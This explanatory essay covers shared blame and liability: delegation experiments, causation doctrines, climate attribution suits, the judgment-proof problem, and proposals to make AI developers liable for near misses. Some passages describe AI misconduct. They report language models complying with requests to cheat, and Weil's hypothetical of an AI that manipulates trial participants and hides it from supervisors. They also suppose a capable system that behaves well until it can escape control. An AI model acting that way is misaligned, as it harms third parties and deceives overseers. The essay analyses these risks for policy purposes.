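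But delegation did not make unfair outcomes more common when punishment was possible. Groups ended up with the unfair split 39% of the time when A could delegate and 38% when A could not. Without punishment, the figures were 80% and 65%. The threat of punishment still protected the recipients, even though the punishment often fell on the wrong person. With only 32 to 36 groups in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of delegation. Bartling and Fischbacher also cite an earlier study by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) in which delegation led to more unfair outcomes.

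Recipients may be right to blame B, who had a free choice. Blaming an intermediary who has no fair option is harder to defend, but Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that people do it. When a player in their experiment delegated to an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair outcomes, people punished that player less, and the intermediary more, than when the player chose the unfair outcome directly. A junior official could likewise take the blame when her superiors have left her only dangerous options.

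Using a go-between can also backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce how the decision-maker had divided some money. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily for an unfair division if the spokesperson announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news. Intermediaries seem to protect the person at the top when they make the decision themselves, but may not when they only announce it.

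### Handing it to a machine

Delegating to a machine might bring less relief from blame, as delegating to a die did, because a machine cannot lose money or feel ashamed. But it may make it easier for people to avoid admitting to themselves what they have asked for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which people saw ten rolls of a die and reported the numbers, earning one US cent for each pip they reported. They could earn more by lying, and nobody punished them for it.

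Of the people who reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. Others had to let a simple program report for them. The share who were honest fell to about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for the program, to about 50% when they chose the examples used to train it, and to about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". This first study had 597 participants. A second study, with 801, gave very similar results among those who chose to delegate.

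The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so somebody who picked at random would have looked honest 14% of the time. That makes the size of the drop in honesty uncertain. Köbis and colleagues also compared the numbers the programs reported, and their main findings held, so the direction of the drop is more certain.

When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked AI models to cheat about as often as they asked humans to, but the models complied more often. When asked to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of such requests across this task and a second one about evading tax, even though refusing cost them money. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting the die to the end of each request reduced the models' compliance most. Companies have since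 replaced all four models, so the compliance rates may be out of date. The results with the dial and the training examples don't depend on these rates, because those programs were not language models.

Employees' reluctance to take part in wrongdoing is a safeguard that organisations rarely write down. A manager who wants a safety test falsified normally has to find a subordinate willing to do it, and several may refuse. If an obedient AI agent does the work, the manager can set a target for passing tests and never ask how the agent met it.

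### From students to boardrooms

These experiments show cause and effect well. When Darley and Latané increased the number of voices on a tape, fewer participants helped, and when Bartling and Fischbacher let participants punish, delegation tripled. Records of real disasters rarely allow such clean comparisons, because large organisations differ from small ones in many ways besides size.

These experiments are a poor guide to how large the effects would be in a reactor control room or a ministry. Lying about the die earned people at most 60 cents, while an engineer who stops a launch may lose her career. The harm from not acting is also far greater in real life. In the volunteer's dilemma, only the ratio between the volunteer's loss and the harm if nobody acts matters, so higher stakes could make people either more or less willing to act. Professionals also have training and written duties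 and can talk to one another, which should help, but they have more reason to avoid trouble than a student among strangers because they face their colleagues again the next day.

The seizure also lasted only two minutes, whereas a board may hear about a weakness in its safety systems every quarter for ten years. The repeated experiments suggest that experience does not solve the problem, but one covered only ten rounds and the other only two. Recipients in Zurich also knew exactly who had delegated and who had chosen, and could respond at once, while the public seldom knows that much about a board's decisions.

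Boards seem to value the chance to shift blame. Bartling and Fischbacher quote the McShane Group, a firm that supplies temporary executives to companies in trouble. It advertised that they could make the unpopular decisions and leave, so that the permanent leaders would start "untainted by any residual negative feelings". An advertisement cannot show how often companies hire people for this reason. A large employer could produce better evidence by randomly assigning each safety warning to either one named manager or a whole team, then comparing how long the problems took to fix.

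## Proving who caused a harm with many contributors

An organisation can be plainly careless and still owe its victims nothing, because the victims must also prove that the harm would not have happened but for its carelessness. When many firms contribute to one disaster, each may be able to say truthfully that the disaster would have happened without its contribution.

### When the but-for test fails

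Suppose two factories leak poison into a town's reservoir, and either leak alone would have made the water deadly. Neither factory is a but-for cause of the deaths, since the other would have poisoned the town anyway. The but-for test also fails when each contribution is tiny. If a thousand farms each wash a little fertiliser into a lake and the fish die, the fish would probably have died with 999 farms too.

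The looser test that Braham and van Hees apply to committees can deal with both cases. If fertiliser from 600 farms is enough to kill the fish, each of the thousand farms is a necessary part of many sets of 600, so each is a cause. American courts often ask whether an act was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The factories would meet that test, but an individual farm might not. Neither test determines how much each contributor should pay.

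Sometimes one defendant caused the harm, but nobody can find out which one. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. A victim in a civil case must normally show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, but each hunter had only a 50% chance of having fired the pellet. The California Supreme Court reversed the burden of proof, so each hunter had to show that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury.

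That seems fair when both suspects were careless and one of them certainly did it, but it is much harsher with 200 suspects. Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not tell which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let her sue a group of makers that together had a substantial share of the market. Any maker that could not prove it hadn't made the pills would pay in proportion to its share of sales.

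Under this rule a firm may pay for injuries that a rival's pills caused, but over many cases the errors should roughly cancel out. A firm with 20% of sales pays about 20% of the total damages, which is close to the harm its own pills did. This works only if the product is uniform, because only then does a firm's share of sales match its share of the danger. Courts in several other states refused to follow California, objecting to damages against firms that might not have caused the victim's injury.

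### Who covers an insolvent firm's share?

In 1988 the California Supreme Court confirmed that each maker of the drug DES owed only its own market share of the damages. The victim therefore loses the share of any firm that has closed or that she did not sue. Under joint and several liability, the remaining defendants bear this loss instead.

Suppose three firms cause $10 billion of damage, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the 30% firm is insolvent and can pay nothing.

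| | Liability by share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A (50%) pays | $5 billion | $7.14 billion |
| Firm B (30%, insolvent) pays | $0 | $0 |
| Firm C (20%) pays | $2 billion | $2.86 billion |
| Victims receive | $7 billion | $10 billion |

The last column assumes that A and C split B's unpaid $3 billion five to two, in proportion to their own shares. The victims don't have to wait for that split, because they can collect the full $10 billion from either A or C. If A also failed, C would owe the full $10 billion, five times its own share.

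The choice between the two rules depends on who should bear the risk that a wrongdoer cannot pay. The victims did nothing wrong, which favours joint and several liability. That rule also gives firms a reason to avoid working with reckless or badly funded partners. But it can ruin a minor contributor, and it encourages lawyers to look for the richest defendant rather than the one most at fault. Neither rule helps until somebody establishes that the firms caused the damage and in what proportions.

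### From a company's emissions to a local loss

Climate change has far more contributors than the DES case, but each contributor's share is easier to measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emitted it, so a share of emissions is a reasonable measure of a share of the warming. Every large emitter also adds something to every heatwave, whereas each DES victim was harmed by only one company's pills. It is harder to connect a company's share of worldwide emissions to a loss in one place.

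Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, make this connection in stages.

1. They take a company's past emissions from the Carbon Majors database, including the emissions from customers who burned its fuel.
2. They simulate the climate twice, once as it was and once without that company's emissions. The difference is the company's effect on global temperature.
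3. They estimate how that change in global temperature altered extreme heat in each region.
4. They use the past relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to turn the extra heat into lost income.

Thousands of simulations give a range of results, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025).

According to Dartmouth's *Study Lays Out Scientific Path to Recouping Climate Costs*, emissions from 111 companies cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with the five largest emitters accounting for $9 trillion of that. For Chevron alone, Callahan and Mankin give a very likely range of $791 billion to $3.6 trillion, with the heaviest losses in tropical regions that did least to cause the warming. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, so a court that accepted the method would still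 have a lot to decide about the amount. The figures cover only extreme heat and leave out other damage, such as that from rising seas.

This method avoids the usual failure of the but-for test because losses from heat rise gradually with temperature. A court can ask how much smaller the loss would have been without Chevron's emissions, rather than whether Chevron caused the heatwave, which would probably have happened anyway. The method suits lost crops or wages better than damage to a house behind a sea wall, because a small extra rise in the water may flood the house completely or not at all.

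Even with gradual losses, the damage attributed to each firm can depend on the starting point. Suppose damage grows with the square of the warming, and two firms each cause one degree. Together they do $4 billion of damage, but either alone would have done $1 billion. Removing one firm from the warmed world would prevent $3 billion of damage, so counting each firm this way attributes $6 billion to the pair, more than the actual damage. Counting what each firm would add to an unwarmed world attributes only $2 billion to the pair. A court would have to choose a rule, such as dividing the $4 billion by share of emissions.

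The same choice affects how to read *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025), which examined 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and traced their severity to 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. About a quarter of the heatwaves would have been virtually impossible in the climate of 1850–1900. Even the emissions of Elgaugol, the smallest of the 180 producers, were enough to make 16 of the 213 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than in that climate.

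This comparison starts from a world without warming, while the but-for test starts from today's climate and removes one company. The result therefore doesn't prove that a small coal company caused 16 heatwaves. Quilcaille and colleagues estimate that climate change made the median heatwave of the 2010s 1.68 °C hotter, and that the 166 smaller producers together contributed 0.38 °C of this. That averages about 0.002 °C each, which nobody would notice. An event that becomes 10,000 times more likely may also remain very rare if it was nearly impossible before.

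### Does the evidence meet a court's standards?

Scientists may be holding their evidence to a higher standard of proof than civil courts require. Attribution studies presented in court typically have confidence levels above 90%, according to *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*, while a civil claim usually needs only to be more likely true than not.

But high confidence about a region does not establish what happened to a particular plaintiff. *Climate change attribution and legal contexts* (Lloyd and Shepherd, 2021) describes how this problem arose in *Juliana v. United States*, a suit against the federal government. The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth used the storyline approach, which takes a weather event as given and explains how warming made it worse. The government's expert objected that Trenberth had not connected his conclusions to the plaintiffs' local circumstances.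 Some later work does make that connection, such as *Social inequalities in climate change-attributed impacts of Hurricane Harvey*, which attributes flood damage to climate change at the level of individual homes.

No model can determine which party in the supply chain should answer for an emission. One company extracts the oil, another may refine it, and a motorist burns the fuel. Quilcaille and colleagues attribute the whole chain's emissions to the producer, and call this a modelling choice that leaves open broader questions about business responsibility. A judge could accept all the climate science but split the emissions between producers and users, which would reduce the damages considerably.

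Many American plaintiffs say the oil companies' wrong was to deceive the public about climate change. Justin Mankin thinks that evidence of this deception, combined with his attribution method, strengthens their cases. But if deception was the wrong, the but-for question is how much harm would have occurred if the companies had told the truth and people had burned somewhat less fuel. Callahan and Mankin instead remove all of a company's emissions, which overstates the harm from the deception unless an honest company would have sold no fuel.

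### A Peruvian farmer's claim in Germany

In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, sued the German energy company RWE because he feared that melting ice would cause a glacial lake to flood his home in Huaraz, Peru. RWE had no power stations in Peru, but he put its share of industrial greenhouse gas emissions at 0.47% (later revised to 0.38%) and asked it to pay that share of the cost of protecting the town, about €17,000.

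The Higher Regional Court in Hamm rejected the claim in May 2025 because its expert put the chance of a flood reaching the house within 30 years at about 1%, which the judges considered too small a threat. They accepted, however, that German property law could in principle require a large emitter to pay for protective measures in proportion to its share of emissions. The distance of thousands of kilometres between the emitter's power stations and the threatened house would not rule out liability.

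Lliuya therefore lost on the last causal link, from the melting glacier to his house. The court did not need its view of RWE's liability to reach this result, and other courts are free to disagree with that view. Still, it shows that a judge can apply liability by share to climate change without making one company pay for everybody's emissions. Some American plaintiffs have asked for much more. In a complaint that Callahan quotes, municipalities in Puerto Rico claimed that oil companies were "jointly and severally" a substantial cause of the 2017 hurricanes.

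### American suits and superfund laws

U.S. courts have spent years considering whether state law can apply to climate damage at all. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in 2018 for the costs of heat, wildfires and other damage. The Colorado Supreme Court let the suit continue in May 2025. The companies then took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which agreed in February 2026 to decide whether federal law rules out such claims and whether it could hear the case at this stage.

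At the hearing on 5 October 2026, the companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, argued that air pollution across state borders is a federal matter. He said that if the suit went ahead, some 90,000 municipalities could make energy policy through juries. Grist's *Supreme Court wrestles with who should pay for climate change* (2026) reports that he also suggested Boulder could sue him for refilling his car. Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, replied that the companies could sell as much fuel as they liked if they stopped deceiving people about it. The Pulse of NH's *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* reports that Justice Elena Kagan compared the suit to earlier ones against makers of tobacco and opioids, while Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw a "wall of precedent" against it.

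Justice Samuel Alito took no part, so the Court could split 4–4, which would leave the Colorado decision in place (CBS News, *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*). The Court had not yet ruled as of 20 November 2026 (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026, *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*). A win for Boulder would only allow its case to proceed towards a trial, where the companies could still contest causation. As of May 2025, no climate suit anywhere had produced liability damages, Insurance Journal reported.

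Some states have passed laws to try to avoid the problem of proof. New York's Climate Change Superfund Act of 2024 set a total charge of $75 billion over 25 years for companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2024. Each company was strictly liable for a share proportional to its emissions. A company with 10% of the covered emissions would have owed $7.5 billion, or $300 million a year. The law resembles *Sindell*, with shares based on emissions instead of sales, except that New York would not have had to prove its losses in court.

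Two federal judges struck down New York's Climate Change Superfund Act. On 31 August 2026 Brenda Sannes held that the federal Clean Air Act overrides it, and on 23 September P. Kevin Castel agreed and barred the state from enforcing it. New York appealed both decisions on 23 October, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York’s Climate Change* (2026). Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026) notes that a similar law in Vermont remains in effect while a court considers a challenge to it. Legislators in Minnesota have introduced a similar bill, and legislators in Washington and Connecticut plan to, according to Mother Jones' *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (2026).

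In both of these defeats, the judge relied on the division of power between the states and the federal government, and would have reached the same result even if the attribution science were perfect.

### Could more liability make things worse?

Making it easier to sue whenever a catastrophe is possible could do harm. *Litigating Catastrophe*, a student note in the *California Law Review*, argues that some liability makes society more fragile. Its main example is wildfire in the American West. For much of the twentieth century the U.S. Forest Service put out fires as fast as it could, so dead wood accumulated and later fires grew larger. Deliberate small burns reduce that danger, but they occasionally get out of control.

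The federal government is generally immune from suits over its employees' policy choices, and courts usually apply that immunity to decisions made while fighting a fire. They are less likely to apply it to starting a planned burn, because detailed rules leave officials less discretion. An official who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to burn less, even if that makes a disastrous fire more likely.

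The note proposes that liability is most likely to help when no regulator already deals with the risk, when the defendant created the risk rather than trying to reduce it, and when the suit addresses the underlying cause. By these criteria, suits against oil companies probably help and some wildfire suits do harm. The author accepts that two case studies cannot settle the question. The distinction between creating a risk and reducing it also matters outside wildfire cases. In a pandemic, for example, a vaccine maker might hold back a useful product for fear of being sued over rare side effects.

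The first criterion has become harder to apply to American climate policy. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which had supported its power to regulate them. Judge Sannes held that the withdrawal made no difference, because Congress had still given the agency the decision whether to regulate. Under that ruling, a federal law can block state claims even when the regulator chooses not to act, which is when the note's argument for liability is strongest.

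Weaver and Kysar (2017), in *Courting Disaster*, defend climate suits on different grounds. They admit that climate change fits badly into tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Kysar had earlier described it as so complicated that it makes "both all of us and none of us responsible". Yet they argue that courts should address the merits of these claims. Besides ordering compensation, a court can declare that a harm was an injustice and not merely bad luck. They think that judges who use weak procedural arguments to avoid the question suggest that the law has nothing to offer when the stakes are highest.

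Their argument holds even if the victims lose. The court in Hamm heard evidence, decided that the threat to one house was too small and explained what a stronger claim would need, which is useful to both emitters and victims. Boulder's case has not reached that stage in eight years. The objection that elected legislators should decide who pays is serious, but it does not explain why New York's law failed, since elected legislators had passed it. The American dispute is largely about which level of government may act, which a court cannot dismiss as a technicality.

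### When the source itself is in dispute

During the Boulder hearing, Russell compared his case to one in which somebody in California releases a virus that does mass damage in Colorado. The comparison assumes that everyone knows who released the virus. The main sources of climate change are well documented, and the argument is over how to divide the harm, but investigators still cannot agree on the source of Covid-19. An expert group that advises the World Health Organization reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to a spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not provided much of the information the group had requested. State immunity is another obstacle to claims against China.

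The doctrines that help with many contributors do not help much when a virus may have come from either a laboratory or a wildlife market. Liability by share requires suspects whose contributions are comparable, but the laboratory and the market are competing explanations for a single event. Reversing the burden of proof worked in the hunters' case because both had been careless and one of them had certainly fired the pellet, whereas a laboratory may have been careful and may never have held the virus.

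A court could instead make a suspect pay according to the probability that it was the source. If there were a 30% chance that a careless laboratory had started a $10 billion epidemic, it would pay $3 billion. Under the ordinary rule it would pay nothing, and laboratories whose escapes were always too hard to prove would have far too little reason to be careful. But the 30% would be little more than a guess if experts disagreed about how to weigh the evidence. A laboratory could also lower the figure by destroying its records.

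A narrower reversal of the burden of proof seems more defensible. If a laboratory withholds or destroys records it had a duty to keep, a court can presume that those records would have counted against it. This would give laboratories a reason to preserve evidence, and a careful laboratory could use its records to clear itself. The approach would still require a court with jurisdiction over the laboratory, and records detailed enough to show which viruses the laboratory held before the outbreak.

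## When no one can pay for the damage, or no court is left to order it

A victim who identifies the right company and proves it caused her loss can still collect only what the company has. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, faced at least $40 trillion in potential claims over the opioid crisis, according to *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*. People who had suffered a potentially deadly addiction might have received as little as $3,500 under the first plan a bankruptcy court approved.

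That is hard on victims, and a company that could never pay for a disaster also has less reason to prevent one.

### Why a firm ignores harm beyond its assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard model of this effect. In it, an owner with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 in damages treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000, because that is all anyone can take from him.

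Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *H* the harm. Society does best when the firm chooses the *x* that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

A firm with assets *A* under strict liability instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *A*)

where min(*H*, *A*) is whichever of the two is smaller. If the firm can pay for all the harm, the two sums are the same and it takes the right amount of care. If it can't, it takes too little, and if its assets are low enough it takes none.

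Suppose that a safety measure costs $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It saves society $10 billion a year in expected harm (0.1% of $10 trillion), so it is well worth the money. But a firm with $500 billion in assets, counting everything it could lose, such as the value of its future profits, saves only $0.5 billion a year (0.1% of $500 billion), so it declines. It would need $2 trillion in assets to break even.

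The firm has even less reason to make a disaster smaller. If a different measure left the chance at 0.2% but cut the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, it would save society $18 billion a year on average but save the firm nothing, since either disaster would bankrupt it.

The model leaves out the harm that managers themselves would suffer in a global catastrophe, but including it would add little to their incentive to prevent one. If the disaster would give each manager a one-in-ten chance of dying, the $2 billion measure lowers her yearly risk of death by one in 10,000. A manager who values her life at $10 million would value that reduction at $1,000 a year, and a thousand such managers would together value it at $1 million a year.

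Shavell describes two problems that arise when a firm can't pay for all the damage it might cause. The firm may take too little care, and it may engage in an activity that it should avoid altogether. In his example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, though it would have built something else if it had to bear the whole risk.

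A negligence rule reduces the first problem, because a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing even if the accident happens. If courts treated the $2 billion measure as reasonable care, skipping it would expose the firm to a 0.2% chance of losing $500 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. The firm would still skip the measure, but the assets it would need to break even on it fall from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. This improvement depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is, which is doubtful for a new technology. A negligence rule also does nothing about the second problem, since a careful firm pays for none of the harm that happens despite its care.

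Such a firm will also not choose to insure itself. If the owner with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, 70% of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Many economists therefore favour compulsory insurance.

### Evidence from oil wells and chemical plants

The prediction that limited assets make firms careless has held up fairly well where economists could test it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers insurance for AI companies, calls the evidence from environmental liability strong. Two studies used changes in American law to separate the effect of limited assets from the effects of other differences between firms.

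The first concerns oil and gas drilling in Texas, where many small firms run only a few wells. When a well runs dry, its owner should plug it so that it does not contaminate groundwater, but a small firm could go bankrupt and leave it open. In 2001 Texas passed a rule that required drillers to buy cover for clean-up costs they could not pay themselves. From March 2002, each firm had to comply at its next yearly licence renewal. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose the date. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this timing to measure the rule's effects.

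About 10% of firms normally left the industry each year, and the rule raised that by five to seven percentage points. Nearly all the extra firms that left were small. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix*, 28% of the smallest fifth of firms left in the first year of the rule, up from 17% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. The smaller firms' output fell by about 5%. Before the rule, small firms that left abandoned about 0.09 unplugged wells for each lease they operated. This fell to about 0.03 afterwards.

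The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers committed fewer violations of water protection rules after the new rule took effect, while large drillers committed about as many as before. Some of the improvement came from better practice, but many of the firms with the worst records left, and larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. The results for violations and abandoned wells are less secure than those for departures because they rest mainly on comparing the years before and after the rule, while the timing of licence renewals provides further evidence on departures.

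In the second study, the law changed in the opposite direction. Some federal appeals courts used to make a parent company pay to clean up a bankrupt subsidiary's toxic site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited this to parents that had run the site themselves. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where parents gained protection with plants in regions where courts already used a narrow rule. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies, and they made comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals.

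Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also cut pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15–17%. Akey and Appel found no significant change in output or employment, so higher production does not explain the extra pollution. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, which fits Shavell's model, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay. Investors seem to have recognized the value of this protection, since shares in the parents with the most to gain rose about 1% more than expected around the oral arguments.

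Together, the studies support both of Shavell's predictions. In Texas, firms gave up risky work when they had to pay for the damage. After *Bestfoods*, plants took less care when their parent companies were no longer liable for it.

Neither study involved harm on a global scale, though. Large Texan drillers hardly reacted to the insurance rule, presumably because they could already pay for their own damage. But a firm's size alone is not reassuring, because its assets matter only relative to the harm it could do. A company worth $500 billion could pay for only 5% of a $10 trillion disaster, the same share as a driller with $50,000 and a $1 million clean-up bill. The 5–9% rise in pollution followed a fairly narrow ruling, so it gives little idea of how strongly a company would react to a shortfall of trillions.

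### When the disaster removes the court

Shavell's model assumes that a court will collect whatever the firm has. A global catastrophe could destroy the courts or the firm. Let *s* be the chance that both survive. The firm's expected penalty is then *p*(*x*) × *s* × min(*H*, *A*). If *s* is one half, the $2 billion safety measure is worth $250 million a year to the firm, half as much as before.

Since *s* tends to fall as the harm grows, a worse disaster can bring a smaller penalty, and human extinction would bring none. A $1 trillion disaster that leaves the courts intact would cost the firm all of its $500 billion. If a $10 trillion disaster left only a one-in-five chance that a court could act, the expected cost to the firm would be $100 billion. A firm that cared only about liability would therefore spend up to five times as much to avoid the smaller disaster.

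*The tragedy of the uncommons*, by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), describes this kind of underdeterrence among other problems. The title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which many people each take a little too much from a shared resource, such as a fishery, until they ruin it. Communities often avoid that outcome because they notice the fish getting scarcer and agree on limits, but they get no such experience with rare catastrophes. People also tend to overlook dangers when they can't remember an example, which Wiener calls the unavailability heuristic, and to become numb when there are very many victims.

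Wiener argues that this inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is. Doctors may be uncertain about a new drug, but they learn more with every patient who takes it. A haulier knows he must test his brakes because brakes have often failed before. A disaster with a yearly chance of 0.2% happens on average once in 500 years, so courts would have no series of earlier cases from which to work out what a careful firm does.

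But precautions can create dangers of their own. In a 2005 review of two books on catastrophe, Wiener gives the example of an attempt to deflect an asteroid that instead breaks it into several pieces, which are more likely to hit the Earth.

One of those books was *Catastrophe* (2004) by Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, who tried to estimate the loss from human extinction in dollars. The U.S. government valued a life at about $7 million when it assessed health rules. Posner used only $50,000, to show that precautions were worthwhile even at a very low figure. He counted the 6 billion people then alive and, arbitrarily, another 6 billion in future generations, which gave a loss of $600 trillion. Wiener thinks this is far too low, and points out that at $7 million each, the loss of the people then alive would be $42 quadrillion.

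If an experiment had a one-in-a-million chance each year of ending humanity, then even by Posner's low estimate of the cost of extinction, it would be worth spending up to $600 million a year to remove that risk. Liability would give a firm with $500 billion in assets reason to spend at most $500,000 a year, because it can't lose more than it owns, and only if it expected a court to survive. Posner's own proposals include reviewing new scientific projects for catastrophic risk, taxing greenhouse gas emissions, and setting up an international agency on biological weapons, none of which relies on anyone suing after the event.

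### The effect of delay

Some disasters would leave the courts intact but take decades to appear. The delay weakens the penalty because companies care less about money they will lose later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, losing $500 billion in 30 years is equivalent to losing about $116 billion today. The $2 billion safety measure would then be worth about $116 million a year to the firm instead of $500 million.

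Delay also gives a solvent company time to pass its liabilities to an insolvent one. The oil industry again provides evidence, because owners pay to plug a well at the end of its life. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 per well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that American wells often change hands, especially those that earn little, and that low-earning wells are particularly likely to go to firms with lower revenue. After the sale, the wells produce about as much as comparable ones, but their new owners are less likely to plug them.

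Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, since small firms can run old wells more cheaply. But the seller also sheds a future cost that the buyer may never pay. A rule that makes only the well's owner liable when the bill arrives will miss the company that profited from it.

### Charging for the disasters that nearly happened

If a court cannot punish a firm after a catastrophe, it could punish the firm for smaller accidents that came close to one. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes this for companies that develop advanced AI. He would make them strictly liable for the harm their systems do, and add punitive damages (payments beyond what compensates the victim) whenever an accident shows that the company had been risking an uninsurable disaster.

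In Weil's example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates some into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Several of the manipulated participants suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate these victims. But the accident also shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with the same fault might wait for a chance to escape human control. Under Weil's rule, the company would also pay for having taken that risk.

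The AI company Anthropic took a different view in a letter to California lawmakers, favouring deterrence by "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" over enforcing rules before any harm occurs. Weil replies that this cannot work for the worst cases, because nobody can sue over human extinction, and even the deaths of a million people would bankrupt the company responsible.

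His idea could restore the incentive for the firm with $500 billion in assets. A $10 trillion disaster would leave $9.5 trillion unpaid. At a yearly chance of 0.2%, the expected unpaid damage is $19 billion a year. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses for every disaster, or about two a year. If each led to an award of $9.5 billion, the awards would also total $19 billion a year.

Suppose the $2 billion safety measure halves both the number of near misses and the chance of disaster. It then saves the firm one $9.5 billion award a year, plus the $0.5 billion it saved before. The total of $10 billion equals the benefit to society, so the firm adopts the measure. This no longer works if near misses are so rare that the necessary award exceeds what the firm can pay.

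| Near misses per disaster | Award needed for each | Award the firm could pay | Yearly value of the safety measure to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $9.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $10 billion |
| 10 | $950 billion | $500 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 1 | $9.5 trillion | $500 billion | $1 billion |

Weil compares 1,000 near misses per disaster with ten, and doubts that punitive damages would make firms guard against the most extreme risks if there were only ten. In this example, ten would be enough to make the $2 billion measure worthwhile for the firm, but not an equally effective measure that cost $6 billion, even though society would gain from that one too. With only one near miss per disaster, the firm would reject both measures.

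The table also assumes that every near miss leads to a successful lawsuit. If only one in four did, and courts did not raise the awards to make up for it, the measure would be worth about $2.9 billion instead of $10 billion to the firm in the first row.

### Are there enough near misses?

Nobody knows which row of the table applies, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare with the number of smaller accidents. The answer probably depends on how a system fails. A system that makes clumsy mistakes will cause plenty of small harms before a large one, but one that understands its situation might behave well until it could do something irreversible, giving little or no warning. Punitive damages would be least effective against the second kind of system, which is the danger that worries Weil most. He accepts that if warnings turn out to be rare, governments may need another approach,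 such as requiring companies to get a regulator's approval before they release a system, as drug companies already do.

A company could also prevent the near misses without making a disaster any less likely. In the example, eliminating all its near misses would save a company $19 billion a year in awards, nearly twice what the genuine safety measure is worth to it. In a comment on the post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes this problem. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one.

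In the clinical trial, the company could stop the AI system from contacting patients. That would prevent another such lawsuit but leave the system just as deceptive. Training it not to deceive anyone, if the company knew how, would reduce both risks. Weil's condition is sensible, but it requires the court to answer another difficult technical question, and it cannot help if companies hide near misses or pay victims to keep quiet.

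### Can a jury estimate the risk?

A jury would have to set damages for a disaster that did not happen. In the example, the right award would be $95 billion if there were 100 near misses for every disaster, but $95 million if there were 100,000. An expert could find either figure reasonable, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. Weil says that courts would need to make these estimates and that researchers should make it a priority to develop methods for them, which implies that the methods do not exist yet.

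Posner's book is a discouraging precedent. He was an experienced judge and wrote over 300 pages, but he put no figure on the losses from abrupt climate change because he could not assign it a probability. He called his estimate of the benefits of particle accelerator experiments a "wild guess".

Mistakes by juries would matter less if they were random, because a firm that expects many cases responds to the average award, and awards that are too high would offset those that are too low. But disagreement about catastrophic risk from AI is far from random. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* notes that most objections to Weil's proposals come from people who doubt that the risk exists or that the proposals could ever pass. A juror who doubted that the risk exists would award nothing extra, however well the formula worked. A juror who had just heard days of evidence about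 a frightening accident might award too much.

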